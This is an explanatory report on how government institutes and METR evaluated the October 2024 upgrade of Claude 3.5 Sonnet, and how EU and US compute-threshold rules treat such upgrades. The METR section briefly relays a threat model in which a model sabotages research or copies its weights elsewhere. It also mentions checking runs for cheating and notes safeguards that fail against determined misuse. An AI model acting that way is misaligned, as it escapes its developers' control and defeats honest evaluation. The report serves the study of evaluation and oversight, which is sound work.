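US AISI supplied a Python interpreter and common biology software packages because the experts had also been free to use tools for those two sets. The tools significantly raised the October model's score on sequence questions but made no clear difference to its score on cloning. Because real users have access to such tools, tests that leave them out can therefore underestimate a model.

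US AISI's scoring may have slightly favored the models over the experts. The experts could skip questions, and the institute gave them credit for each skipped question equal to the odds of a random guess. An expert's educated guess would probably have done better. The model's lead on sequence questions was small, so this scoring could account for part of it.

The institutes published the main biology results as charts without exact figures. According to NIST, the October model performed about as well as the reference models, so there is no sign of a large improvement over the June model. UK AISI withheld its biology findings and gave no reason.

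Both institutes also found that the October model's built-in safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person from misusing it. Earlier research had found the same problem in other public models.

### Limits, criticism and Anthropic's response

The institutes had only short access to the model, so they expected users, who would have much longer, to discover techniques that improved on their results. UK AISI tried only one agent design in its cybersecurity tests. Both institutes spent far less on running the models than people would have cost for the same work. An attacker with a larger budget could make more attempts or build a better agent. The scores are therefore closer to a lower bound on what the model could do than to a best estimate.

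The tests left out some important skills. The cybersecurity tests did not cover tricking people into giving access, and they included very few expert-level tasks and none at the level of government hackers. The biology tests measured general research skills and deliberately left out knowledge of weapons. Multiple-choice questions also let a model eliminate wrong answers without knowing the right one. US AISI thought that experiments comparing people doing real laboratory work with and without a model's help would give better evidence.

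UK AISI's data also had problems. The institute ran some of the software and reasoning tasks fewer times than planned. It may also have recorded some technical failures as failures by the agent, though it believed it had dealt with most of these cases. Automatic scoring could reject good work over minor formatting errors, and staff did not check every run.

Outside reaction focused on biology and the safeguards. The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* argues that in any other industry, a product with dangerous abilities and weak safeguards would be recalled. The group, which campaigns for AI regulation, wanted Congress to give US AISI a formal legal basis. It also pointed out that other developers were widely thought to be less careful than Anthropic.

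The results support the argument about safeguards, but the argument about biology goes beyond them. The October model beat experts only on sequence questions. It was significantly worse at laboratory procedures and cloning, which matter more to anyone who wants to make something. The comparison with a recall also assumes that the model failed a safety test, but the institutes had set no pass mark. The group could reply that this is the real problem, because without a pass mark no result could have counted against the release.

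Anthropic mentioned the joint test in the October model card as part of its work with outside experts, along with an assessment by METR. It did not include the institutes' findings in the card or say whether they had affected the model or the terms of its release. Anthropic kept the model under ASL-2 based on its own tests. The institutes found no large jump in cybersecurity or biology, which is broadly consistent with that decision, but they did not test the model against Anthropic's thresholds, so their results could not confirm it.

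### The same two models, a month later

On 18 December 2024, the institutes published a second joint test, of OpenAI's o1. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* lists the June and October versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the reference models. The institutes changed parts of the set-up but ran many of the same tasks, so the report also provides a second comparison of the two versions.

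The table compares the two rounds, using results from US AISI and UK AISI (2024) for the second. For MLAgentBench, US AISI had raised the attempts per task from five to ten and the message limit from 60 to 100, and it reported eight tasks instead of nine.

| Test | First round: June | First round: October | Second round: June | Second round: October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, single attempts | 25.3% | 26.5% | 26.2% | 29.8% |
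| Cybench, Pass@10 | 35% | 32.5% | 32.5% | 35% |
| MLAgentBench | 46% | 57% | 30% | 49% |
| Fake API task | 50% | 20% | 50% | 60% |
| Profit calculations | 30% | 87% | 63% | 93% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 27% | 38% | 33% | 40% |
| GAIA, middle level | 15% | 24% | 21% | 29% |

Some scores changed by more than the gap between the two models, even though neither model's weights had changed. The October model's success rate on the fake API task tripled, and the two Sonnets switched rank on Cybench's Pass@10. In the second report, the institutes acknowledged that their error bars did not cover differences caused by agent design.

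The British cybersecurity results changed too. In the first round, UK AISI named four challenges that the October model solved and the June model did not. In the second round, the June model solved at least three of them, including the only one that required apprentice-level skill, so those apparent gains had come from chance or the set-up.

Other gains held up. The October model led again in all six of the original reasoning families, although its lead on the profit calculations fell from 57 points to 30. Its lead on MLAgentBench grew to 19 points, with a standard error of about six points in a task-by-task comparison. Together, the two rounds provide evidence of a real improvement in research-style questions and machine-learning work, but little evidence of one in cybersecurity.

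When tested, o1 showed a clearer gain in cybersecurity, solving 45% of the Cybench challenges in ten attempts. It solved every challenge that any of the other models did, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them could.

### Government testing in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, the British institute became the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both continued to test unreleased models under their new names.

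In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A spokesperson told Axios that the 2024 partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under revised terms (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Developers now often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, which is much deeper access than the British testers seem to have had to the June model.

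The US government has since added a second voluntary route, through a June 2026 executive order that set up secret tests of models' cyber abilities. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), if a model reaches a classified threshold, the government asks participating developers for up to 30 days of access before they release it to selected partners. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The article criticises this because no outside expert can catch mistakes.

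Rozen reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026) that the White House completed the details in August. It had still not published them as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Cooperation between the two countries broke down for a few weeks that autumn. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had reportedly asked both companies to keep the new models from the British institute until American officials had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, quotes a US official as saying this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". The stated reason was that the government wanted to secure American systems first (Reuters, *White House Asks OpenAI,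 Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026).

The administration reversed the request in October, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). American developers can again give the British institute early access, though neither the companies nor the president's representatives had commented when the news came out.

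The dispute suggests that governments expect to test updated versions as well as new models. Claude Opus 5.5 was a new version in an existing line, and American officials still wanted to examine it before British officials did. But no public rule guarantees such a test. CAISI's agreements are voluntary, and the 30-day request depends on a classified threshold for cyber ability. An upgrade with an unchanged name could reach that threshold, but one like the October model, which improved mainly in other areas, might not.

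## How outside measurements sized the jump, and why they disagree

METR, a research organisation, also tested the October model before its release and promised a report when the model came out, according to the blog post *Claude Sonnet 3.5.1 and Haiku 3.5*. METR used 77 tasks that test how well an agent works without help. It found that the June model did as well as people could in about 35 minutes, and the October model as well as they could in about an hour. This gain is much clearer than most of those the two institutes found.

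### Time horizons

METR chose tasks in cyberattacks, AI research, general software engineering and the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers and keep running. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* describes a slightly later version of the collection, in which the tasks take people between five minutes and eight hours. METR made the tasks easier than the real activities, so a model that fails them probably can't do those activities, but passing doesn't necessarily mean a model is dangerous.

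To turn the results into a single number, METR uses the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. The length is the time a skilled person needs, however long the model takes. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out the method:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that gives less weight to one very slow attempt. Where no one succeeded, a researcher estimates the length.
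2. The model attempts each task about eight times.
3. The researchers fit a curve that relates the model's success rate to the length of the task.

The curve has the form *p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*), where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the task's length, *h* is the model's horizon, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half for any *β*. Each task in a group of similar tasks counts for less, so that a large group does not dominate the result.

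METR has since changed its tasks twice. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the latest revision, which added 73 tasks and removed 15. Its table of changed estimates omits both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Wikipedia's *METR* article, which reproduces METR's results as of February 2026, includes their revised figures.

| Measurement | Tasks | June model | October model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
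| METR's first figures | 77 | about 35 min | about 60 min | 1.7 |
| Kwa and colleagues, 2025 | 170 | 18.2 min | 29.0 min | 1.6 |
| Revised tasks, 2026 | 228 | 11 min | 20 min | 1.8 |

The June model's horizon fell by more than two-thirds between the first measurement and the last, although its weights had not changed. METR's estimate for DeepSeek-V3 also fell, from slightly over 30 minutes to 18. A horizon in minutes therefore means little unless you know which tasks it was measured on. The ratio between the two Sonnets was much steadier, at 1.6 to 1.8, but the three task collections overlap heavily, so their results aren't independent.

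### How certain the ratio is

Kwa and colleagues list the two Sonnets' horizons without confidence intervals, but the intervals for similar models are wide. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon on the original tasks was 56 minutes, with a 95% interval from 28 to 94, and GPT-4o's was 9.2 minutes, with an interval from 4.2 to 18.1. If the two Sonnets' horizons were also uncertain by a factor of about two either way, their intervals would overlap heavily.

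That overlap exaggerates the doubt about which model was better. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) identifies the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty, and both models faced the same tasks. A set with many easy tasks would raise both horizons. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues trust the trend across models more than any one model's horizon, and the ratio between the two Sonnets' horizons is likewise more trustworthy than either horizon alone.

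Errors in the human times also affect both models. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts by its professionals fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Such errors make the figures in minutes doubtful, but they are unlikely to have favoured the October model over the June one.

Changing the scaffold can distort a comparison more. When METR moved to new testing software in 2026, it re-ran some models on the original tasks. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, a factor of 1.5, which is nearly as large as the whole October upgrade. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's barely changed. Kwa and colleagues used one scaffold for both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a change of scaffold can't explain their result. But they had spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time getting the best out of the June model, and made at most minor changes for the October model. If this biased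 the comparison, it made the upgrade look smaller.

### What a longer horizon means for success rates

A horizon that grows by 60% sounds like a large gain, but the curve turns it into a modest rise in success. METR also publishes 80% horizons, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. On the original tasks these were about three minutes for the June model and five for the October model, which implies a *β* of roughly 0.77 for both. The formula then gives these success rates:

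| Length of task | June model | October model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 90% | 93% |
| 30 minutes | 40% | 49% |
| 2 hours | 19% | 25% |
| 8 hours | 7% | 10% |

The gap between the two curves is largest, at nine points, for tasks of about 23 minutes. It is small for very short and very long tasks because both models nearly always succeed at the former and nearly always fail at the latter.

The estimates support Anthropic's view that the October model had not reached the checkpoint in its safety policy, which is the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. On METR's tasks, the model would complete about a quarter of those that take two hours. The people METR timed were also new to the projects, and someone familiar with the code would usually be faster. In a small experiment on METR's own software, the staff who maintained it finished tasks 5 to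 18 times as fast as outside professionals.

### The hardest tasks

METR also has a set of machine-learning research problems called RE-Bench, and human experts get eight hours for each one. In one problem, the agent has to build a program that predicts missing words without using division or exponentiation, so a memorised solution is little help. Barnes showed preliminary RE-Bench results for the October model in the talk where she complained about Anthropic's naming. METR's report on DeepSeek-V3 found DeepSeek-V3 substantially worse than either version of Sonnet.

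Kwa and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if it matched the average score of experts who had worked for seven to nine hours. The June model succeeded in 5% of attempts and the October model in 11%, which is roughly three successes and six, since there were seven problems and about eight attempts at each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did much better on METR's other tasks, succeeded in only 4%. These counts are too small to show whether the upgrade helped with research problems of this length.

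### Compared with releases that got a new name

The October model came out 124 days after the June one, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed 125 days later, but only the second upgrade got a new version number. The table compares the two upgrades with other releases, using figures from METR and from Kwa and colleagues where available, and from Wikipedia's copy of METR's results for the rest.

| Step | New name? | Horizon, original tasks | Horizon, revised tasks |
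|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus to June model | Yes | 6.4 to 18.2 min (2.8x) | 4 to 11 min (2.8x) |
| June model to October model | No | 18.2 to 29.0 min (1.6x) | 11 to 20 min (1.8x) |
| October model to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 29.0 to 56 min (1.9x) | 20 to 60 min (3.0x) |
| Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.1 | Yes | 86 to 114 min (1.3x) | 101 to 101 min (1.0x) |

The step to Claude 3.7 Sonnet was larger than the October upgrade on both collections, but by very different amounts. HCAST is a set of 97 varied software tasks that supplied most of the original collection's longer tasks. The October model succeeded on HCAST 46% of the time, eight points more than the June model, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet added another 12 points. On this measure, the October upgrade was about two-thirds the size of the next step.

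The jump was still larger than the step from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.1, which Anthropic gave a new number. On the original tasks, the interval for the Opus 4.1 estimate is 56 to 215 minutes, so that step could have been larger or smaller than the table suggests, but the revised tasks show no sign of an improvement.

The October upgrade's gain was close to what leading models usually gained in four months. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled every 207 days since 2019, which implies a factor of 1.5 over the 124 days between the two releases. METR's revised tasks give a faster doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, or a factor of 1.9 over the same period. The upgrade's measured gains of 1.6 and 1.8 fall between those two figures.

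### Other developers' updates

OpenAI also released several models under the name GPT-4. The first came out in March 2023, and GPT-4 Turbo, which METR lists as GPT-4 1106, followed in November. On METR's original tasks, the horizon rose from 5.4 to 8.5 minutes, a factor of 1.6, the same as for the October upgrade. On the revised tasks, it rose only from 3.5 to 3.6 minutes.

Even in the revision, METR ran GPT-4 1106 on its old testing software because OpenAI was withdrawing the model. GPT-4o had scored lower on the new software, and GPT-4 1106 might have too, so the revised figures could hide a real improvement from GPT-4 1106 to GPT-4o. The October upgrade still had a lead in the revised figures.

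In April 2024 OpenAI replaced the November preview with another model under the name GPT-4 Turbo. Its horizon on the original tasks was about seven minutes, slightly shorter than the preview's, and its success rate on HCAST was 23%, compared with the preview's 30%. The intervals are wide enough that the new model may not have been worse, but METR's tests provide no evidence that the update made it a better agent.

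DeepSeek kept the name R1 when it updated its reasoning model in May 2025, adding only the date, as R1-0528. The updated model had a horizon of 32 minutes on the original tasks, compared with 18 for DeepSeek-V3, from which DeepSeek had built the first R1. Some of that gain came with the first R1, but Wikipedia's table has no figure for that model, so the gain from the May update alone is unclear.

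Of these examples, the October upgrade is the clearest case of a large gain under an old name. GPT-4 Turbo's April update also kept its name but brought no gain.

### Why one software score rose 15.6 points and another rose 2

The largest disagreement is between two software scores. The score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to Python projects, rose from 33.4% to 49.0%, while the UK institute's software engineering score rose from 64% to 66%.

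Most of this disagreement comes from one task, building a fake copy of Anthropic's API, which counts for a sixth of the UK score. The October model's success rate on that task rose from 20% in the first round of tests to 60% in the second, while the June model's stayed at 50%. Using the second-round result in the first-round average raises the October model's software score to about 73% and the gain from two points to about nine.

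That is close to the eight-point gain on HCAST. The UK institute adapted more than half of its software and reasoning tasks from METR's, so the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated tests would be. A smaller open question is why repairs in SWE-bench Verified improved by nearly 16 points when other software work improved by eight or nine.

#### Easy and impossible tasks

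A test made up of tasks that both models can do will show no gain. METR's original collection includes 66 one-step tasks, such as choosing which of four files is most likely to contain a password. The June model got 100% of these right and the October model 99%. At the other extreme, both Sonnets failed almost completely on the UK institute's longest tasks.

SWE-bench Verified has few tasks at either extreme. Most take an engineer less than an hour, and neither Sonnet solved more than half, so the benchmark was well suited to detecting an improvement. But task length can't explain the whole difference. By METR's estimates, the two models were at most about nine points apart at any task length, so even a test made up entirely of 23-minute tasks would not have shown a gain of 15.6 points. The rest must be due to the kind of task, the set-up or the sample.

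#### Chance

HCAST has only 97 tasks. By the formula used earlier, the standard error of its eight-point gain is about seven points, although this overstates the uncertainty because both models attempted the same tasks. The 15.6-point gain on SWE-bench Verified is larger by about the same amount. Chance alone could therefore explain the remaining disagreement, although the SWE-bench Verified gain itself is far too large to be luck.

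#### Scaffolds

The results may disagree partly because the testers divided their effort differently between the two models. Anthropic optimised its scaffold for the October model, which would widen the gap between the models on SWE-bench Verified. METR worked longest on the June model, which would narrow the gap on HCAST. The institutes tuned their agents for both. The order of the results fits this explanation, but no one has published a run that swaps the scaffolds, so it is unknown how much of the disagreement this explains.

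#### The pattern among other models

Across the industry, models' time horizons were growing faster on SWE-bench Verified than on METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to published SWE-bench Verified results and found that horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's tasks. From the June model to the October model, the horizon rose from 5.9 to 16.9 minutes on SWE-bench Verified, a factor of 2.9, compared with a factor of 1.6 on METR's tasks. That is roughly the difference one would expect from the two doubling times.

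Part of the faster growth comes from the benchmark's checkers estimating how long each problem would take an engineer who already knew the code. Kwa and colleagues assigned 3.9 minutes to problems marked as taking less than 15, but the four they gave to professionals new to the projects took 32.9 minutes on average. Underestimating these times makes weaker models' horizons too short, so progress looks faster than it was.

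This distorts the minutes but not the percentage of problems solved. The pattern also rests on only six models, two of which are the Sonnets, but it suggests that the October model's larger gain on SWE-bench Verified was not unique to Anthropic. Other developers' models were also improving quickly on the benchmark, perhaps because they too were being trained for this kind of work.

#### Training aimed at the test's kind of work

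Claude 3.5 Haiku beat the June Sonnet at repairing software but trailed it in customer service, which already suggested training on long coding tasks. Such training would raise scores on SWE-bench Verified more than scores on a mixed set of research, security and software tasks. It would also be a real improvement, at least for people who need help with long coding tasks.

Training of this sort may carry over poorly to ordinary projects. Kwa and colleagues gave the October model six recent tasks from METR's own software, which could not have been in its training data, and had the maintainers grade the results as they would a colleague's work. The model completed one task perfectly in all five attempts, had mixed results on another, and scored zero on the other four. One of the failed tasks, writing simple comments in ten files, took a maintainer less than five minutes. The researchers did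 not include the June model in the experiment, so the results don't show how much of the October model's gain carried over.

The untidiness of real work is a less likely explanation for the different gains. Kwa and colleagues rated tasks on 16 features of real work that tests often lack, such as unclear scoring or mistakes that can't be undone. Models did worse on untidy tasks than expected from the tasks' length. But between January 2023 and May 2025, success on tasks of under an hour rose by about 40 points in both the tidier and the untidier half, so untidiness didn't clearly slow progress.

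The published data explain the UK institute's low figure and rule out task length as the main reason for SWE-bench Verified's high one. They don't show how much chance, a scaffold suited to the newer model, and training aimed at software repair each contributed to the high figure, if at all. Running both snapshots with each scaffold on a large set of new repair tasks would help, but Anthropic has retired both models.

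### Why METR thinks testing before release is not enough

METR found no dangerous level of ability in the October model, but it did not conclude that a test just before release is an adequate safeguard in general. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) sets out its reasons. Tests before release suit products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them. A powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company:

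- Thieves could steal the weights as soon as they exist.
- Employees could misuse the model before anyone outside has tested it.
- The model could pursue goals its developers did not intend, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its weights elsewhere, during training or internal use.

Theft is the hardest of these to undo. A company that finds a problem can withdraw a model from its API or stop its staff using it, but the weights remain worth stealing. METR also objects to secrecy because, if a developer builds a much stronger model and announces it only at release, the public has been exposed to the risk without knowing it and has had no chance to prepare.

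METR still considers testing before release necessary, but it also wants developers to test earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use, and to forecast what the next model will be able to do. It wants strong security and monitoring in place before release. It also wants developers to publish their policies on handling dangerous abilities, backed by much stronger protection for whistleblowers, though it accepts that some details have to stay secret for security reasons.

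The argument is about models far more capable than the October one, which failed half of METR's 30-minute tasks. But it applies to upgrades as much as to new product lines, because a new snapshot poses these risks as soon as its training ends, before the company names it.

Earlier testing takes a lot of work, though, and METR can't do it for every snapshot. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, one evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, because staff have to set up the model, choose a scaffold, make about a thousand runs, and check whether the model succeeded by cheating. METR warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. In May 2026, it had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

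The tasks are also no longer hard enough to measure the strongest models well. METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and professionals have completed timed attempts at only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) describes the revised collection as nearly saturated and calls for longer tasks. METR is also studying how far success on benchmarks carries over to real work, because another 15-point rise on a coding test would not answer that question.

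## How rules based on training compute would treat such an upgrade

A developer can calculate how much compute a training run will need before it starts, while METR can measure a model's abilities only once the model exists. Lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have therefore used training compute to decide which models face the strictest rules. The October upgrade exposes a weakness in this approach, because post-training can make a model much better while adding little to its total training compute.

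### What a compute threshold counts

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its developer shows otherwise, and the developer has to assess and reduce that risk. A US executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold ten times as high, at 10^26. The order was in force when Anthropic released both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, also uses 10^26.

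The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to estimate total training compute. A developer can multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieved. For some large language models, it can instead use *C* ≈ 6*PD*, where *P* is the number of parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and *D* is the number of training tokens. For each token, training takes roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. In one of the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens took about 7.5 × 10^22 operations.

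Training compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data, and developers know it roughly in advance because they have to reserve the chips. The Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main pretraining run. If it will pass 10^25 operations, they have two weeks to notify the Commission. No test of abilities could give such early warning. But the Commission concedes that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do.

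Compute used in post-training also counts towards the total. If a developer generates 100 private practice examples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The same reasoning probably applies to reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the results. Developers can leave out the compute for safety tests, failed experiments and training separate models that grade the answers.

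### How much compute Claude 3.5 Sonnet took

Epoch AI estimates Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training compute at 3.6 × 10^25 operations, based on the model's benchmark scores. Its researchers used models whose compute is known to fit a curve relating score to compute for each benchmark. They then found the compute that matched Sonnet's score on each curve and took the median.

When tested on models with known compute, each left out of the fit in turn, the method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. An error of the average size in either direction would put Sonnet's training compute between 1.6 × 10^25 and 7.9 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU threshold and below the American one. A fivefold error could put it below the EU threshold or above the American one.

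The training compute can also be estimated from the training cost, which Amodei put at a few tens of millions of dollars. If Anthropic paid $2 an hour for each Nvidia H100 chip, and the chips ran at half their peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, $20 million would buy about 1.8 × 10^25 operations and $80 million about 7.1 × 10^25. At $4 an hour, both figures would halve, and the lower one would fall just short of 10^25. The chips and prices are assumptions, since Anthropic has not disclosed what it used.

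According to a correction that Willison (2025) reproduced, Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, in early 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. The earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet was therefore almost certainly below the higher threshold of 10^26 as well, and probably above 10^25.

Epoch AI's list of large training runs has one entry for Claude 3.5 Sonnet because it does not count later releases built on the same model separately. Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines more than 42 benchmarks, has a separate page for each version. The score is 130 on *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Jun 2024)* and 134 on *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Oct 2024)*.

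An estimate based on benchmark scores also can't show how much compute an upgrade added. The October model's higher scores would raise the estimate even if Anthropic had used almost no extra compute, so a regulator would need the developer's own records.

### If post-training added 3 per cent

Suppose training the June model took 3.6 × 10^25 operations, and Anthropic made the October model by giving it new post-training that took another 3%. The upgrade would have taken about 1.1 × 10^24 operations and raised the total to about 3.7 × 10^25. The 3% is hypothetical, because Anthropic has not published the real share.

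A share of this size was plausible at the time. Amodei, describing the industry rather than this upgrade, wrote in January 2025 that every developer was still spending little on reinforcement learning for reasoning, and that raising the budget from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. For a model that cost $40 million, $1 million is 2.5%. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* puts typical reasoning training in that period at 10^23 to 10^24 operations, or about 0.3% to 3% of Epoch AI's figure for Sonnet.

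With 3% added, the model stays above the EU threshold and below the American one. An upgrade of this size could push a model over a threshold only if the earlier version was within 3% of it. The change might not show up in official figures, since the Commission accepts estimates that are off by up to 30%.

The gain in ability could be much larger than the added compute suggests. Anthropic roughly estimated that, across the industry, four months of post-training improved a model as much as a 40% increase in training compute would, but a regulator counting operations would record an increase of only 3%.

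Larger reinforcement-learning runs have weakened this objection to compute thresholds. Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, reports that Cursor scaled up reinforcement learning twentyfold for its coding model Composer 1.5 and used more compute in post-training than in pretraining the base model. The blog says no other developer has plainly disclosed this, so the post-training share at Anthropic or OpenAI is unknown. The table shows how different shares would affect a model that started at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

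| Hypothetical share added | Compute added | New total | More than a third of the original? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.11 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^25 | No | No |
| 40% | 1.4 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 100% | 3.6 × 10^25 | 7.2 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 200% | 7.2 × 10^25 | 10.8 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |

An upgrade that doubled this model's total training compute would still leave it below the American threshold, but the same doubling would take a model that started at 6 × 10^25 operations above it.

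### The EU: one model from pretraining onwards

The Commission's guidelines define a model broadly. A model begins with its main pretraining run, and any further development by the same developer, before or after release, counts as part of the same model. The Commission chose this definition because developers keep changing, compressing and merging models, which makes it hard to say where one ends and another begins.

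If the two Sonnets share a pretrained base, as seems likely, they would be one model under these guidelines, however much the second improved on the first, and Anthropic would not have had to notify the Commission again in October. If Anthropic pretrained again, the October model would be a new one. It would need its own documentation and, above 10^25 operations, its own notification, even if it were no better than the old one.

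Even if both versions count as one model, the developer must keep the technical documentation up to date and, for a model with systemic risk, continue assessing the risks for as long as the model exists. The guidelines suggest more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions.

A gain in ability can also change a model's legal status in two ways. A developer whose model passes 10^25 operations may argue that the model is not among the most advanced and should be exempt. If the Commission agrees but the facts later change substantially, as they could with a large upgrade, the developer has to notify the Commission again. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 operations as a systemic risk if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

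Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and according to the guidelines this deadline applies throughout a model's lifecycle. Anthropic withdrew both Sonnets from its own API well before then. But a company that uses only new post-training to release a much better version of an old model in 2026 would seem to keep the 2027 deadline.

The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation of the AI Act and don't bind developers. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Commission has been able to enforce these obligations with fines since 2 August 2026. The Commission's page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), dates the guidelines to 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown dates them to 2026, but the rules it describes match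 the 2025 text. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the EU's AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects these to intensify.

### When another company does the upgrading

The guidelines treat modifications by another company differently. That company takes on a developer's duties if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as a sign of such a change.

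By Epoch AI's estimate, a third of Sonnet's original training compute would be 1.2 × 10^25 operations. A company that doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it uses a third of the legal threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24 for a model with systemic risk. The hypothetical 3% upgrade took 1.1 × 10^24, which is below both figures. If an outside company had produced the whole October upgrade with that much compute, the compute test would not have made it responsible for the result.

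The Commission expects a modification that uses more than one third of the original model's training compute to change the model significantly, but smaller modifications can too. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) notes that significance is still judged case by case. The Commission could therefore look at test results as well. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach one third and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

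The Commission chose a fraction because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute for a larger model. A threshold set at a fixed number of operations would cover small changes to large models but not big changes to small ones.

### The Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes much closer to testing whether an upgrade matters. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which independent experts drafted, a developer gives the AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable. The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation.

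The chapter's examples closely fit the October upgrade, and include a material change in a model's abilities through further post-training or access to additional tools. The chapter also lists "computer use" among the abilities that could be a source of systemic risk. A developer that deliberately makes such a material change must complete a full new risk assessment before releasing the changed version.

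Anthropic could have argued, as it did under its own safety policy, that computer use did not add to catastrophic risk. That argument would be harder to make under the Code, which lists a material change in ability as grounds for an update. The developer still decides first what is material, but the AI Office sees the report and can question it.

Developers face fewer requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one on tests of general ability and of each risk, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. The October model's gain on SWE-bench Verified was not minor. Without this exemption, the developer normally has to bring in independent evaluators. The chapter suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

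For a company's most capable models, the chapter also requires an updated report at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, will be replaced by a better one within a month, or qualifies as similarly safe. Between reports, developers run lighter tests at points they choose, such as a certain amount of additional compute or a new stage of training. This schedule resembles the six-month condition in Anthropic's 2024 policy. On its own, the schedule would not have forced a new report in October 2024, four months after the June release.

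### California and New York

SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. A series of upgrades can therefore bring a model under the law, even if its first version was below the threshold.

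A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model above the threshold or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one (quoted in Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks in the report.

The law does not define "substantially modified". The term might refer to the amount of new training, the change in abilities, or new uses such as operating a computer. An upgrade with the October model's gains would probably count as substantial under either of the last two readings. The developer has to judge this first, though the state's attorney general could challenge that judgement.

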